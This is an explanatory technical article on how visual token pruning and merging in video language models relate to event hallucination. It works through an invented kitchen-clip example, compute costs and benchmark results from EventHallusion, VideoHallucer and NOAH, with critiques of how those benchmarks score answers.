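# Visual token compression and event hallucination in video language models

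## How a video language model reads a video, and what compression removes

A video language model is a neural network that takes a video and a written prompt and produces text, either a description of the video or an answer to a question about it. It first converts the video into visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words of the prompt. Each visual token is a vector of a few thousand numbers that represents one patch of one frame. Even a short clip yields thousands of visual tokens, and processing them takes most of the computation needed to produce an answer. Visual token compression is any step that reduces the number of visual tokens, either by dropping some (pruning) or by combining several into one (merging). Many methods remove 80 or 90 percent of them.

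Video language models sometimes describe actions or events that did not take place in the video, an error called event hallucination. Several studies find more of these errors when a model has less of the video to go on, as one would expect, but others find that scores hold steady or even improve. Knowing what the tokens are and what each compression method removes helps explain how both can be true.

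### From clip to answer

In an invented sixteen-second clip, a man carries a carton of eggs into a kitchen, sets it on the counter beside an unlit stove with a frying pan on it, glances at his phone for about a second, and walks out. Someone gives the clip to LLaVA-OneVision-7B and asks what the man does. This open model from 2024 has about 7 billion parameters and is the standard test model in this field.

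A sampler picks 32 frames at even intervals, here one every half second, and discards the rest of the footage. Each frame then passes separately through a vision encoder, a network that converts an image into vectors. *LLaVA-OneVision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that uses an encoder named SigLIP, which takes a frame resized to 384 by 384 pixels and outputs 729 vectors, one for each cell of a 27 by 27 grid. A projector, which is a small two-layer network, maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. For the 7B model, *Visual Context Window Extension* (2024) reports that a pooling step then shrinks the grid to 14 by 14, which leaves 196 tokens per frame. Pooling is already a kind of compression, and it reduces the number of vectors by nearly three quarters. But it is part of the model's standard design, so studies treat the 196 tokens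 per frame as the full set.

Thirty-two frames of 196 tokens each make 6,272 visual tokens. *Unified Spatiotemporal Token Compression for Video-LLMs at Ultra-Low Retention* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. The question adds perhaps twenty text tokens. The retention ratio is the share of the original visual tokens kept after compression, so 10% retention leaves about 627, or roughly twenty per frame. The glance at the phone occupies two frames. If the hand and phone cover four patches in each, eight of the 6,272 tokens contain evidence of the glance.

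The system joins the visual tokens to the question tokens in one sequence and hands it to the language model, in this case a version of Qwen-2. The model then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

p(y | v, x) = ∏ p(y_t | v, x, y_<t)

Here v stands for the visual tokens, x for the question, y_t for the answer token at step t, and y_<t for everything the model has written before that step. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and the software picks one and appends it to the answer. The probabilities always add up to one, so the software always has a token to pick, however little information v contains. The choice also depends on x and y_<t. Once the answer includes "the man sets down the eggs and", those words influence the continuation, as does the language prior, which is the model's learned expectation of what people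 usually say next.

### What the saving consists of

The usual estimate of the cost of processing the input, in floating-point operations, is

L(4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm)

where L is the number of layers in the language model, n the number of input tokens, d the length of each token's vector and m the inner width of the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that works on every token separately. The term 4nd² covers the projections that prepare tokens for attention, 2n²d the attention step itself, in which the layer compares tokens with one another, and 2ndm the feed-forward block. Compression changes only n. At 10% retention the two terms that contain a plain n fall to a tenth, and the one with n² falls to a hundredth.

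At this length, the squared term contributes only a minor part of the saving. The 7B version of Qwen-2 has 28 layers, with d = 3,584 and m = 18,944. With n = 6,272, the formula gives 40.8 trillion operations, and the squared term, which comes from attention, accounts for about a fifth of them. With 627 tokens the total is 3.4 trillion, or 8.3% of the original. *HoliTom* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two totals for this model. The gain in speed is smaller than the cut in operations. The full *HoliTom* method reduces operations to 6.9% of the original, and the first word of the answer arrived 2.28 times sooner. The formula leaves out the vision encoder, which still has to process all 32 frames, and choosing and merging tokens also takes time.

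### Where information goes missing

Information is first lost at frame sampling. Sampling 32 frames from an hour of video leaves almost two minutes between frames, and no later step can recover what happened in those gaps. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) gives an example from Video-LLaVA, an older model that takes eight frames from a video of any length. Given a scene of celebration, the model described "a group of men playing soccer on a field" as coming before it. *LLaVA-Mini* attributes this to training on so few frames, which rewards a model for filling in what lies between them. This explanation is plausible, but it covers only one example.

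Spatial pruning chooses which tokens to keep within each frame. The rule for choosing them, called the selector, most often relies on attention scores. In an attention layer, each token assigns weights that sum to one across the tokens in its frame, according to how well its "query" vector matches their "key" vectors. In matrix form this is A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where each row holds the weights one token gives and each column holds the weights one token receives. A token's score is the average of its column. For example, if a frame had only three tokens, with the rows (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the column averages would be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and a selector that keeps one token would keep the second. Some encoders have a special summary token, the CLS token, and selectors then score each patch by the attention it receives from that token. SigLIP, as these models use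 it, has no CLS token, so selectors average the columns instead.

Scores from the vision encoder do not depend on the question, so the tokens in the kitchen clip have the same ranking whether the user asks about the eggs or the phone. A high score also does not guarantee useful content, since some tokens, called attention sinks, receive much attention but carry little meaning.

Temporal pruning removes tokens that barely change from one frame to the next. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the common rule, which compares the token at patch i in frame t with the token at the same patch in frame t+1 and prunes if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold τ. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. The tiles behind the stove give 32 nearly identical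 tokens, and one is enough. A lower threshold prunes more. *HoliTom* uses 0.8 by default and 0.65 when the target is to keep 10% of tokens. At 0.65, a patch may change a fair amount and still count as unchanged. Rules that compare only neighbouring frames can also miss slow changes. As a pan gradually fills with water, each frame can be similar enough to the next for the rule to prune the pan's tokens, although the first and last frames look quite different.

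Temporal pruning alone does not come close to reducing a video to 10% of its tokens. At the 0.8 threshold, it left 79% of the tokens on average across the four benchmarks Shao and colleagues used. It could remove about 43% on MVBench, a set of short clips, but only 9.3% on EgoSchema, a benchmark of longer videos. Most of any aggressive reduction therefore has to come from a looser threshold or from selecting patches within each frame, which can drop some distinct patches to keep others.

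Unlike pruning, merging lets every token contribute to the result, but that contribution can be small. *FastVID* (2025) gives a chosen "anchor" token a weight of 0.6 and divides the remaining 0.4 among the tokens merged into it, so if there are ten, each contributes 4%. If one of those ten showed a phone, little of the phone would remain in the merged token. *FastVID* also gives an example of a competing method merging the body of a guitar into the background.

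Pruning can also take place inside the language model, after its early layers have processed every token. By then, other tokens may have absorbed some of the information in the pruned ones, and the question can guide which tokens to prune. However, this doesn't reduce the computation in those early layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the first two layers take 2.9 trillion of the 40.8 trillion operations, even if every visual token is pruned after that.

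### Five pruning methods

Most of the experiments on compression and hallucination use a handful of methods that need no retraining of the model.

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces FastV, which keeps all visual tokens through the first layers of the language model, often the first two, and then drops those that receive the least attention. The method is based on a measurement in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image model. In its later layers, image tokens received on average 0.21% of the attention that system prompt tokens received.

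*VisionZip* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of visual tokens before they reach the language model. It keeps the "dominant" tokens, those with the highest attention scores in the vision encoder, and merges the rest by similarity into a small number of "contextual" tokens to retain some information about minor details.

*PruneVid* (Huang, Zhou and Han, 2024) splits the video into scenes, averages the patches that stay still throughout a scene, and clusters similar patches within frames. Inside the language model, it then keeps the visual tokens that receive the most attention from the words of the question.

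FastVID splits the video into segments at the points where neighbouring frames differ most. Within each segment, it chooses anchor tokens that have many similar neighbours but are far from other such anchors, then merges tokens into them. It fills the rest of the token budget, which is 60% of the total by default, with the tokens in each frame that score highest on encoder attention.

HoliTom divides the video into segments, choosing the division that lets it merge the most repeated patches into their first appearance. It then keeps the changing patches that receive the most attention and clusters the repeated ones. Its full version merges tokens again inside the language model, averaging those that receive little attention into the most similar tokens it keeps.

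Researchers do not always classify these methods the same way. Kim and colleagues class FastVID as spatial pruning without a temporal part, while Du and colleagues group it with HoliTom as a method that does both in stages. FastVID merges tokens across the frames of a segment, but it has no step that removes a patch because it stays the same from frame to frame. Comparisons of spatial and temporal methods therefore depend somewhat on how FastVID is classified.

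### A shorter sequence with no gaps marked

None of the five methods marks where tokens used to be, so the language model receives a shorter sequence of vectors in the same format as a complete one. In the formula for generation, a reduced v replaces the original and everything else stays the same. FastVID keeps its anchors' original position numbers, which leaves jumps in the numbering, but the model's training did not teach it to treat a jump as missing evidence. The model therefore has no direct reason to write "I cannot tell" instead of a likely guess.

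Besides removing content, compression hurts performance by giving the model unfamiliar input. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on all tokens may struggle when their number drops suddenly. They retrained only the projector, for half an hour on eight processors. With 64 of 576 image tokens left, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 94.0% to 95.2% of its original average score. This suggests that roughly a fifth of the loss came from unfamiliar input, and retraining did not recover the rest.

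Missing content may lead a model to invent events, but the evidence is limited. Huang and colleagues cite the risk of hallucination as a reason to keep the tokens relevant to the question, but do not measure it. Du and colleagues show a case in which HoliTom cut LLaVA-OneVision-7B's visual tokens to 5%, keeping repetitive tokens and losing important ones, and the model misdescribed the video. They chose the case to illustrate a rival method's weakness, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how often. Shao and colleagues found that the same model scored slightly higher with a fifth of its tokens than with all of them, averaging 58.8 against 58.4 over four benchmarks. They suggest that redundant tokens act as noise. However, the margin is small, and the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of general video understanding, which do not measure how often a model invents events.

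### Token compression in practice

*Compression Tells Intelligence* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of token compression and video file compression, explains that token compression reduces the computation a model has to do. Video file formats such as H.264 and HEVC instead reduce the number of bits needed to store or transmit a video while keeping the pixels close to the original. The two are normally independent. LLaVA-OneVision turns the kitchen clip into 6,272 tokens whether the file takes up two megabytes or two hundred. Poor file compression may blur the phone, but it does not shorten the token sequence. Some newer systems connect the two. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) uses the number of bits a video format assigns to each part of a video to guide where visual tokens should go, on the reasoning that motion takes many bits to encode. For its 8B model, this improved the location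 of events in time by 9.7 points over ordinary frame sampling.

Commercial services offer settings that lower the number of tokens per frame. Google's developer page *Media resolution* lists at most about 70 tokens per video frame by default for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, and 280 at the "high" setting. For video, "low" and "medium" are the same as the default. Google says 70 tokens are sufficient for most action recognition and description tasks, and recommends 280 for dense text or small details, but gives no error rates to support this advice. The default sampling rate is one frame per second, and Google's guide to video input warns that fast action may lose detail. At the default settings, the kitchen clip would come to sixteen frames and 1,120 visual tokens, with the phone in one frame or perhaps two. Google has not published how Gemini arrives at 70 tokens per frame, so the lower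 count does not necessarily come from pruning of the kind described above.

Google also offers an "agentic" mode on several recent Gemini models, in which the model requests the parts of a video it needs and can change the frame rate and resolution as it goes. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos, with about 7% higher quality. Unlike silent pruning, the model's requests record which parts of the video it has loaded.

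Pruning itself is also used in released products. *Efficient Video Sampling* (2025) describes a method that removes patches that stay the same from frame to frame and keeps the frames with the most movement. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025), a report on an open model, reports that the method at least doubles the speed of video processing with little or no loss of accuracy. The instructions for running that model in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, are titled *Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL* and include a setting for the share of video tokens to prune, with zero turning pruning off. The operator chooses the value, and the person asking the question may never learn it.

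### Invented events, invented objects and omissions

Suppose the model answers that the man cracks two eggs into the frying pan. This is an event hallucination, a statement that an action or event took place in the video when it did not. The man, the eggs and the pan are all in the video. Only the action is false, and it is what someone would guess from the objects alone. If the model writes that a kettle stands on the stove, that is an object hallucination, because the video contains no kettle. A single good frame can show that the kettle isn't there, but ruling out the egg-cracking requires the whole stretch of time in which it could have happened.

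An omission is a failure to report an object or event that is present in the video. An answer that leaves out the glance at the phone is incomplete but contains no false statement. Omission is a more direct result of compression than event hallucination is. If a selector discards the eight tokens that show the phone, the model has no visual evidence of it to report. An event hallucination also requires the model to fill the gap with something else. The prompt affects how likely this is. When asked for a description, the model can leave out whatever it has no evidence for, but the question "Does the man crack the eggs?" calls for a yes or a no.

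The errors can also occur together. If the model writes that the man scratches his ear before he leaves, it misses the phone and reports an action that didn't happen, and the scorer has to decide whether to count one error or two.

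## EventHallusion: testing for invented events with questions and descriptions

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) built *EventHallusion*, a benchmark that tests video language models for event hallucination. It has about 400 videos and 711 prompts, of which 409 are yes/no questions and 302 ask for a description. The clips average 11 seconds, according to *ARGUS* (2025), a later benchmark for video captions. Researchers who study pruning also use EventHallusion. Kim and colleagues, for example, treat its score as a proxy for how much fine visual detail a pruned model still has. Whether a lower score means more invented events depends on the questions and how the answers are marked.

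### Three groups of videos

Zhang and colleagues trace event hallucinations to two biases that models pick up in training. The first is the language prior. People drinking coffee appear so often in text that a model may report coffee-drinking whatever the video shows. The second, which they call vision-language correlation bias, comes from the captioned images that teach models much of what they know about vision. A person shown with a bicycle in these images is usually riding it, so a model may infer riding when it sees the two together.

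The "Misleading" group tests models' reliance on the language prior. Its videos show everyday events, and each question asks about another everyday event that does not occur in the video. In one clip a man kneels and works on a bicycle tyre, and the question is "Is the person in the video sitting on a bicycle and riding it?" The correct answer is no, but ShareGPT4Video, an open model from 2024, answered yes. A similar question about the kitchen clip would be whether the man cracks the eggs.

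The other two groups use unusual events to test for the correlation bias. In the "Entire" group, the rare event fills the whole video. One clip shows people standing in the traffic lane while a car uses the zebra crossing. The question is whether the car is in its lane, waiting for pedestrians on the crossing, as would usually be the case. In the "Mix" group, something rare interrupts something common. For example, a woman paddling on a board falls into the water, and the question is "Did any accident or anything unexpected happen in the video?" The correct answer is yes. Other Mix questions are about whether someone did something "in the entire video".

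To choose the rare events, Zhang and colleagues showed each candidate video to three annotators and kept it only if all three found the event uncommon. They also blurred any captions printed on the videos so that a model couldn't read the answer.

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, count 109 Entire, 193 Mix and 95 Misleading videos, 397 in all. The percentages in the original results fit 114, 193 and 102 yes/no questions in these groups, so a few videos have more than one question. Each Entire and Mix video also has one description prompt, for a total of 302 prompts.

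### How the answers are marked

For yes/no questions, only the first word of the answer counts. This makes marking easy and repeatable, but a strict first-word rule gives no credit to a correct answer in an unexpected form. For example, when asked whether a certain person was driving a white car, ShareGPT4Video correctly replied that the person "is indeed driving" it, but its answer began with "The".

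*Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Video-LLaVA's accuracy on EventHallusion fell to exactly 0 in one training run. A model that always answered "yes" or always answered "no" would have scored above 0, because each is the correct answer to some of the questions. The model had probably stopped producing usable answers, rather than hallucinating on every question.

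Descriptions need a model to judge them, so Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each description with one annotated event and prompted it to consider only events and actions, not objects or setting. GPT-4o checks whether the description agrees with the annotated event for an Entire video, and whether it mentions the unexpected event for a Mix video.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original tests, LLaVA-NeXT-Video had the best yes/no score of eight open models, 64.79%, but the judge accepted only 6.29% of its descriptions. GPT-4o reached 91.93% and 48.01%. Three people who took the test got nearly everything right. When Zhang and colleagues asked about the objects in the same videos, two of the models did about as well as people, so the footage was evidently clear enough and the models' difficulty was with the events.

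Newer open models do better on the yes/no questions, but the 2026 figures below are still well below GPT-4o's from 2024. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives scores by group for two Qwen models. *VADER* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives overall scores for three models, including LLaVA-OneVision-7B. All figures are percentages for unmodified models.

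| Model | Tested by | Entire | Mix | Misleading | All yes/no | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | Zhang and colleagues | 14.91 | 56.99 | 21.57 | 36.43 | 4.30 |
| Video-LLaVA | Zhang and colleagues | 30.70 | 57.51 | 41.18 | 45.97 | 7.62 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Zhang and colleagues | 49.12 | 70.47 | 71.57 | 64.79 | 6.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Zhang and colleagues | 61.40 | 83.42 | 96.08 | 80.44 | 43.38 |
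| GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 83.33 | 92.75 | 100.00 | 91.93 | 48.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Liu and colleagues | 64.04 | 60.10 | 88.24 | 68.22 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Liu and colleagues | 62.28 | 65.28 | 96.08 | 72.13 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Xing and colleagues | – | – | – | 65.00 | – |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Xing and colleagues | – | – | – | 63.57 | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Xing and colleagues | – | – | – | 60.15 | – |

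Qwen3-VL-8B nearly always rejects the false event in a Misleading question, exactly as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro did. Most of its errors are on the rare events.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.13% in one paper and 65.00% in another. No whole number of correct answers out of 409 comes to 65.00%, so Xing and colleagues may have rounded this figure or used a different set of questions. The gap is wider for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which scored 64.79% with 32 frames in the original paper, 57.21% with 8 frames in tests by Liu and colleagues, and 48.66% with 16 frames in tests by Gao and colleagues. The number of frames can't fully explain these differences, since the model scored lower with 16 frames than with 8. The version of the model and the wording of the prompt may also have differed.

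Scores on the description prompts also depend on the judge, since a stricter or more lenient one changes the score even if the descriptions stay the same. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Cai and colleagues used the newer gpt-5.6-luna with the original instructions. Cai and colleagues also combine the yes/no questions and description prompts into one score, the percentage of all 711 that a model gets right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 49.23%, and Video-LLaVA scores 23.35%, or 166 correct answers. In the original tests, Video-LLaVA got 188 correct on the yes/no questions alone, so something besides the judge must have changed.

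Small score differences within one paper also need careful interpretation. With 409 questions, each is worth about a quarter of a point, and the sampling error on a score near 70% is roughly 4 points either way. For the 114 Entire questions alone, the error is about twice as large.

### A failed description may only be incomplete

A description can fail because the model invented something or because it left something out, and the score does not separate the two. One Mix video shows a beluga whale startling a child by opening its mouth. Video-LLaVA described a whale swimming in a pool while a man photographed it. GPT-4o marked this description as a failure because it omitted the whale scaring a child. Another video shows a sheep on a skateboard, which Video-LLaVA described as a goat walking along with a skateboard under its legs. That description also failed, but in this case the model had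 invented an action.

Conversely, a description can pass even if it contains invented events. Suppose the kitchen clip were a Mix video and its annotated event were the glance at the phone. A description in which the man looks at his phone and then fries two eggs would pass because it mentions the glance. An otherwise accurate description that left out the phone would fail.

For Misleading videos, Zhang and colleagues told the judge to reject any description that contained anything unrelated to the annotated event. But the published description scores cover only the Entire and Mix groups, so LLaVA-NeXT-Video's 6.29% means only that it conveyed the annotated event in 19 of 302 descriptions. The other 283 did not necessarily contain invented events.

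Some yes/no errors are also omissions. A model that says nothing unexpected happened in a video where a woman falls off her board has missed an event. Accuracy is therefore a poor stand-in for a hallucination rate, although some papers use it as one. Gao and colleagues report that their method cut LLaVA-NeXT-Video's hallucination rate by 40.69%, but this figure is the relative rise in accuracy, from 48.66% to 68.46%. The share of wrong answers fell from 51.34% to 31.54%, a relative drop of 38.6%, and an unknown portion of the wrong answers were missed events.

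If pruning removes the few tokens that show a brief accident, the model could therefore score lower on the Mix group without inventing more events than before.

### What a model could earn by always saying "no"

A model can also gain points by answering "no" more often, without seeing more of the video. "No" is always correct in the Misleading group. Zhang and colleagues describe the Entire questions as being about a common event that did not take place, so "no" should nearly always be correct there too, although the answer to the question about the white car is "yes". If that were the only exception, a model that always answered "no" would get 215 of the 216 questions in these two groups right, which alone is 52.6% of the full 409.

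The score from always giving the same answer also depends on the Mix group, where the correct answer is "yes" for questions about accidents and probably "no" for most questions about "the entire video". If the Mix answers were evenly split, always saying "no" would score about 76% overall and always saying "yes" about 24%. If two thirds of them were "yes", the scores would be about 68% and 32%. These are estimates from the benchmark's design, not counts from the answer key, and each additional "yes" in the Entire group would slightly lower the score for "no". Still, they suggest that a model might reach Qwen3-VL-8B's 72.13% without watching the videos, whereas GPT-4o's 91.93% is far above that range.

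On the yes/no questions, all eleven models did better on Mix videos than on Entire ones. Zhang and colleagues write that most models do worse on Mix, but that is true only of the descriptions. The yes/no scores fit many models' inclination to say "yes", which is often the right answer in the Mix group. Video-ChatGPT, for instance, got 56.99% of the Mix questions right but only 21.57% of the Misleading questions.

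A method meant to reduce hallucination can produce the reverse pattern. Liu and colleagues changed how Video-LLaVA spreads its attention over the frames, and its overall score rose from 45.72% to 55.99%. It answered 27 more questions correctly in the Entire group and 37 more in the Misleading group, but 22 fewer in the Mix group. Better use of the video may account for some of the gain, but a model that had only become more likely to answer "no" would also improve in the first two groups and get worse in the third.

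### VideoHallucer's paired questions

*VideoHallucer* (2024) describes a benchmark that guards against this by asking questions in pairs. For a clip about making beef tacos, the basic question is whether, based on the video, one should drain off the fat and move the meat to a bowl, and the answer is yes. The other question is whether one should fill the shells and add sour cream, cheese and lettuce. People do that when they make tacos, but the clip does not show it, so the answer is no. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

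A model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" therefore scores zero on such a pair. Random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on single questions. *ELV-Halluc* (2026), a benchmark that also uses pairs, gives the same reason for them in its supplement. In the version Cai and colleagues used, VideoHallucer has 976 pairs in five categories, and the overall score is the average of the five category scores. Researchers can also report how far a model favours one answer, for example as the share of "yes" answers it gives minus the share that should be "yes".

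Gao and colleagues found that the same method can raise a model's score on EventHallusion and lower it on VideoHallucer. They tested SmartSight, which generates several answers and keeps the one it rates least likely to be hallucinated, on LLaVA-NeXT-Video. The EventHallusion score rose from 48.66% to 62.10%, but the paired score on VideoHallucer fell by half, from 38.01% to 19.10%. On VideoHallucer, the model went from saying "yes" 15 percentage points too often to 26 points too rarely. Much of the EventHallusion gain most likely came from this shift towards "no", though such a shift does not always raise the score. DINO-HEAL, a method that gives more weight to visually prominent regions, also made the model say "no" too often on VideoHallucer, but its EventHallusion score barely changed, at 48.90%.

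Paired questions only help if researchers score both answers. For their Qwen models, Liu and colleagues report accuracy on the hallucinated questions alone, where a model could score well by always answering "no". Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 75.50% on this measure. Cai and colleagues, who require both answers to be correct, report 51.96% for the same model. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the stricter rule probably explains much of the gap. Paired accuracy is lower still on *MoHallBench* (2026), a benchmark for invented motion. Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 2.7% and 25.9% on three sets of yes/no questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B never exceeded 0.1%.

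VideoHallucer also covers objects, visual details and the order of events, so it is not a direct replacement for EventHallusion. The taco pair comes from a category of statements that are true in general but not shown in the video, which is close to what the Misleading questions test. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B got 3% of the pairs in this category right, compared with 52% of the pairs about objects and their relations.

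## NOAH: counting invented and omitted events as frames are removed

EventHallusion's description score combines invented and missing events. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) count the two errors separately in *NOAH*, and repeat the count with different numbers of frames. They build each test video by inserting a clip from one video into another. They argue that models favour a coherent story over what the video shows, a tendency they call the narrative prior. The inserted clip should therefore make a model more likely to invent a link to it or leave it out.

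### Building the composites

Lee and colleagues start from ActivityNet-Captions, a collection of videos in which people have described each event and marked when it happens. They pick 1,000 videos with at least four non-overlapping events. For each one, they compare clips from other videos using CLIP, a vision encoder. They average the CLIP vectors over each clip's frames, rank the clips by cosine similarity, and take the most similar, the median and the least similar. Inserting each of these three clips at the start, midpoint or end of the video gives nine composites per video and 9,000 in all, averaging 199 seconds. Gemini 2.0 Flash adds visual detail to the event descriptions, which then serve as the answer key.

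An inserted clip is between 12.5% and 50% as long as the video it goes into. Lee and colleagues set these limits partly so that a model that samples only a few frames would still see the clip. For eight frames, the lower limit is slightly too low. A clip at that limit makes up 11.1% of the composite, while the gap between eight evenly spaced frames is 12.5% to 14.3%, depending on the sampler. The shortest clips inserted at the midpoint therefore fall between the fourth and fifth frames, so a model that leaves one out never received any evidence of it.

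### How the metrics work

A model judge, GPT-4o in the main results, splits each caption into events and compares them with the answer key, without access to the video. Its instructions are to define an event by its participants and action, and to ignore colours, clothing, static background and on-screen text. If a caption mentions a real event but gets the action or a participant wrong, the judge counts the error as a hallucination, not an omission.

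Two of the metrics are simple shares of captions. The caption hallucination rate (CHR) is the share with at least one invented event, and the caption omission rate (COR) is the share with at least one event missing. The other three look inside each caption c and average over all N captions:

EHR = (1/N) Σ (invented events in c / all events in c)

EOR = (1/N) Σ (original events missing from c / all original events)

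IEOR = (1/N) Σ (inserted events missing from c / all inserted events)

These are the event hallucination rate, the event omission rate and the inserted-event omission rate.

Suppose someone inserts into the middle of the kitchen clip a four-second clip of a dog digging up a flower bed. The answer key lists four original events and one inserted event. In the original events, the man carries the eggs in, sets them down, glances at his phone and walks out. A model writes: "A man carries a carton of eggs into a kitchen. He sets it on the counter. He lights the stove. He cracks two eggs into a pan. He fries them. He walks out."

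The caption has six events, three of them invented, so its event hallucination rate (EHR) is 3/6 = 0.5. It misses one of the four original events, the glance at the phone, so its omission rate is 0.25. It also misses the dog, so its inserted-event omission rate is 1. With only this caption in the test, CHR and COR would both be 1. If a second caption had ten events, one of them invented, EHR would be the average of 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.3, but CHR would still be 1.

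CHR and COR distinguish poorly between models. The open models invent an event in 67% to 89% of their captions and omit one in at least 83%. The event-level rates vary more. LLaVA-OneVision-7B has an EHR of 0.278 and an EOR of 0.483 with 8 frames. With 128 frames, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 0.223 and 0.373, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.097 and 0.153.

NOAH also includes yes/no questions, which it scores in pairs, as VideoHallucer does. One set uses 306 false events that people wrote to fit the story of a composite. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got 38.7% of these pairs right, compared with 53.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 79.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

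### From 8 to 64 frames

Lee and colleagues had three open models caption the composites using different numbers of frames. Lower scores are better throughout. LLaVA-OneVision has no 64-frame result.

| Model | Rate | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | EHR | 0.278 | 0.243 | 0.224 | – |
| | EOR | 0.483 | 0.428 | 0.411 | – |
| | IEOR | 0.438 | 0.380 | 0.417 | – |
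| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | EHR | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.325 | 0.215 |
| | EOR | 0.596 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.377 |
| | IEOR | 0.572 | 0.519 | 0.470 | 0.336 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | EHR | 0.431 | 0.382 | 0.344 | 0.367 |
| | EOR | 0.529 | 0.503 | 0.480 | 0.468 |
| | IEOR | 0.755 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.757 |

All three models hallucinate less often and miss fewer original events as the number of frames increases up to 32. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's hallucination rate then rises slightly at 64 frames. The model misses about three quarters of the inserted events at every frame count.

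The largest improvement in the table, mPLUG-Owl3's drop in EHR from 0.325 to 0.215 between 32 and 64 frames, may come from a change of judge rather than the added frames. Lee and colleagues graded the captions from their main test with both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Gemini usually found fewer errors. In the frame experiment, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's 8-frame figures are identical to Gemini's from the main test, where GPT-4o gave an EHR of 0.514, while LLaVA-OneVision's are identical to GPT-4o's. The frame experiment therefore appears to mix the two judges. Between 32 and 64 frames, mPLUG-Owl3's three rates fall by 0.110, 0.129 and 0.134. In the main test, where this model had 16 frames, switching from GPT-4o to Gemini lowers the same rates by 0.103, 0.129 and 0.128. The similarity could be a coincidence, but the range from 8 to 32 frames is safer to rely on, and there mPLUG-Owl3's EHR falls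 only from 0.367 to 0.325.

EHR can also fall when the model invents as many events as before, because it divides by all the events in the caption, including any true ones the model adds. Combining EHR with the omission rate gives a rough estimate of inventions per original event. With 8 frames, mPLUG-Owl3 reports 40.4% of the original events and invents 0.58 events for every true one, or about 0.23 per original event. With 32 frames, it reports 49.4% and invents 0.48 for every true one, or about 0.24 per original event. Its captions became more complete, but the number of inventions hardly changed. By the same estimate, inventions fell by about 15% for LLaVA-OneVision and 24% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. The estimate treats the averages as if they described one typical caption, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

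The answer key can bias the result the other way. With more frames, a model may describe real events that the annotators left out, and the judge will count these as invented. This might be why LLaVA-NeXT-Video's hallucination rate rises at 64 frames while its omission rate keeps falling.

### Do models invent events to keep the story coherent?

Lee and colleagues attribute the frame results to the narrative prior. With fewer frames, the model has less evidence, so it relies more on how a story would normally continue. In one of their examples, BLIP-3-Video, a 4B model, invented an event that joined two unrelated scenes in a resort commercial. In another, it left out a shot of a noise meter that interrupted the story of a vacuum cleaner commercial.

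The frame experiment can't confirm this explanation, because a model given less evidence would make more errors under almost any account of why models guess. A better test would compare composites with the original videos at each frame count. If the narrative prior is responsible, removing frames should increase errors more on the composites than on the originals.

Lee and colleagues come closer in a separate experiment, which gave models eight frames of an original video, then the same eight plus one from the inserted clip. The extra frame raised LLaVA-OneVision's EHR from 0.249 to 0.266 and Video-LLaVA's from 0.483 to 0.523. These effects are small and vary a good deal between captions. Video-LLaVA's hallucination rate rose in 33% of cases and fell in 28%. The models also had to describe the inserted event from a single frame, which makes errors more likely regardless of any tendency toward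 a coherent story.

The same problem affects the result for omissions. LLaVA-NeXT-Video missed 68.4% of the inserted events when it saw eight frames of the clip alone, and 83.0% when it saw only one frame of the clip as part of a composite. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model disregards the clip in favor of the story, but it also had far less visual information about the clip in the composite.

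The effect of similarity is also hard to interpret. LLaVA-OneVision makes more errors when the inserted clip closely resembles the rest of the video. If the model were inventing links between scenes, one might expect more errors with unrelated clips, because connecting them requires more invention. The narrative account could still explain the result if similar clips are easier to fit into the story, but the model may also be confusing scenes that look alike.

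*ELV-Halluc* proposes another cause, in which a model reads individual frames correctly but combines them into the wrong event. For example, a caption might say that the man from the kitchen digs up the flower bed. NOAH would also count this as an invention, so readers cannot use its rates to distinguish the two causes.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the composites are less natural than real footage, but point out that television series and advertisements also cut between unrelated scenes. The results are therefore more relevant to edited video than to a continuous recording such as the kitchen clip.

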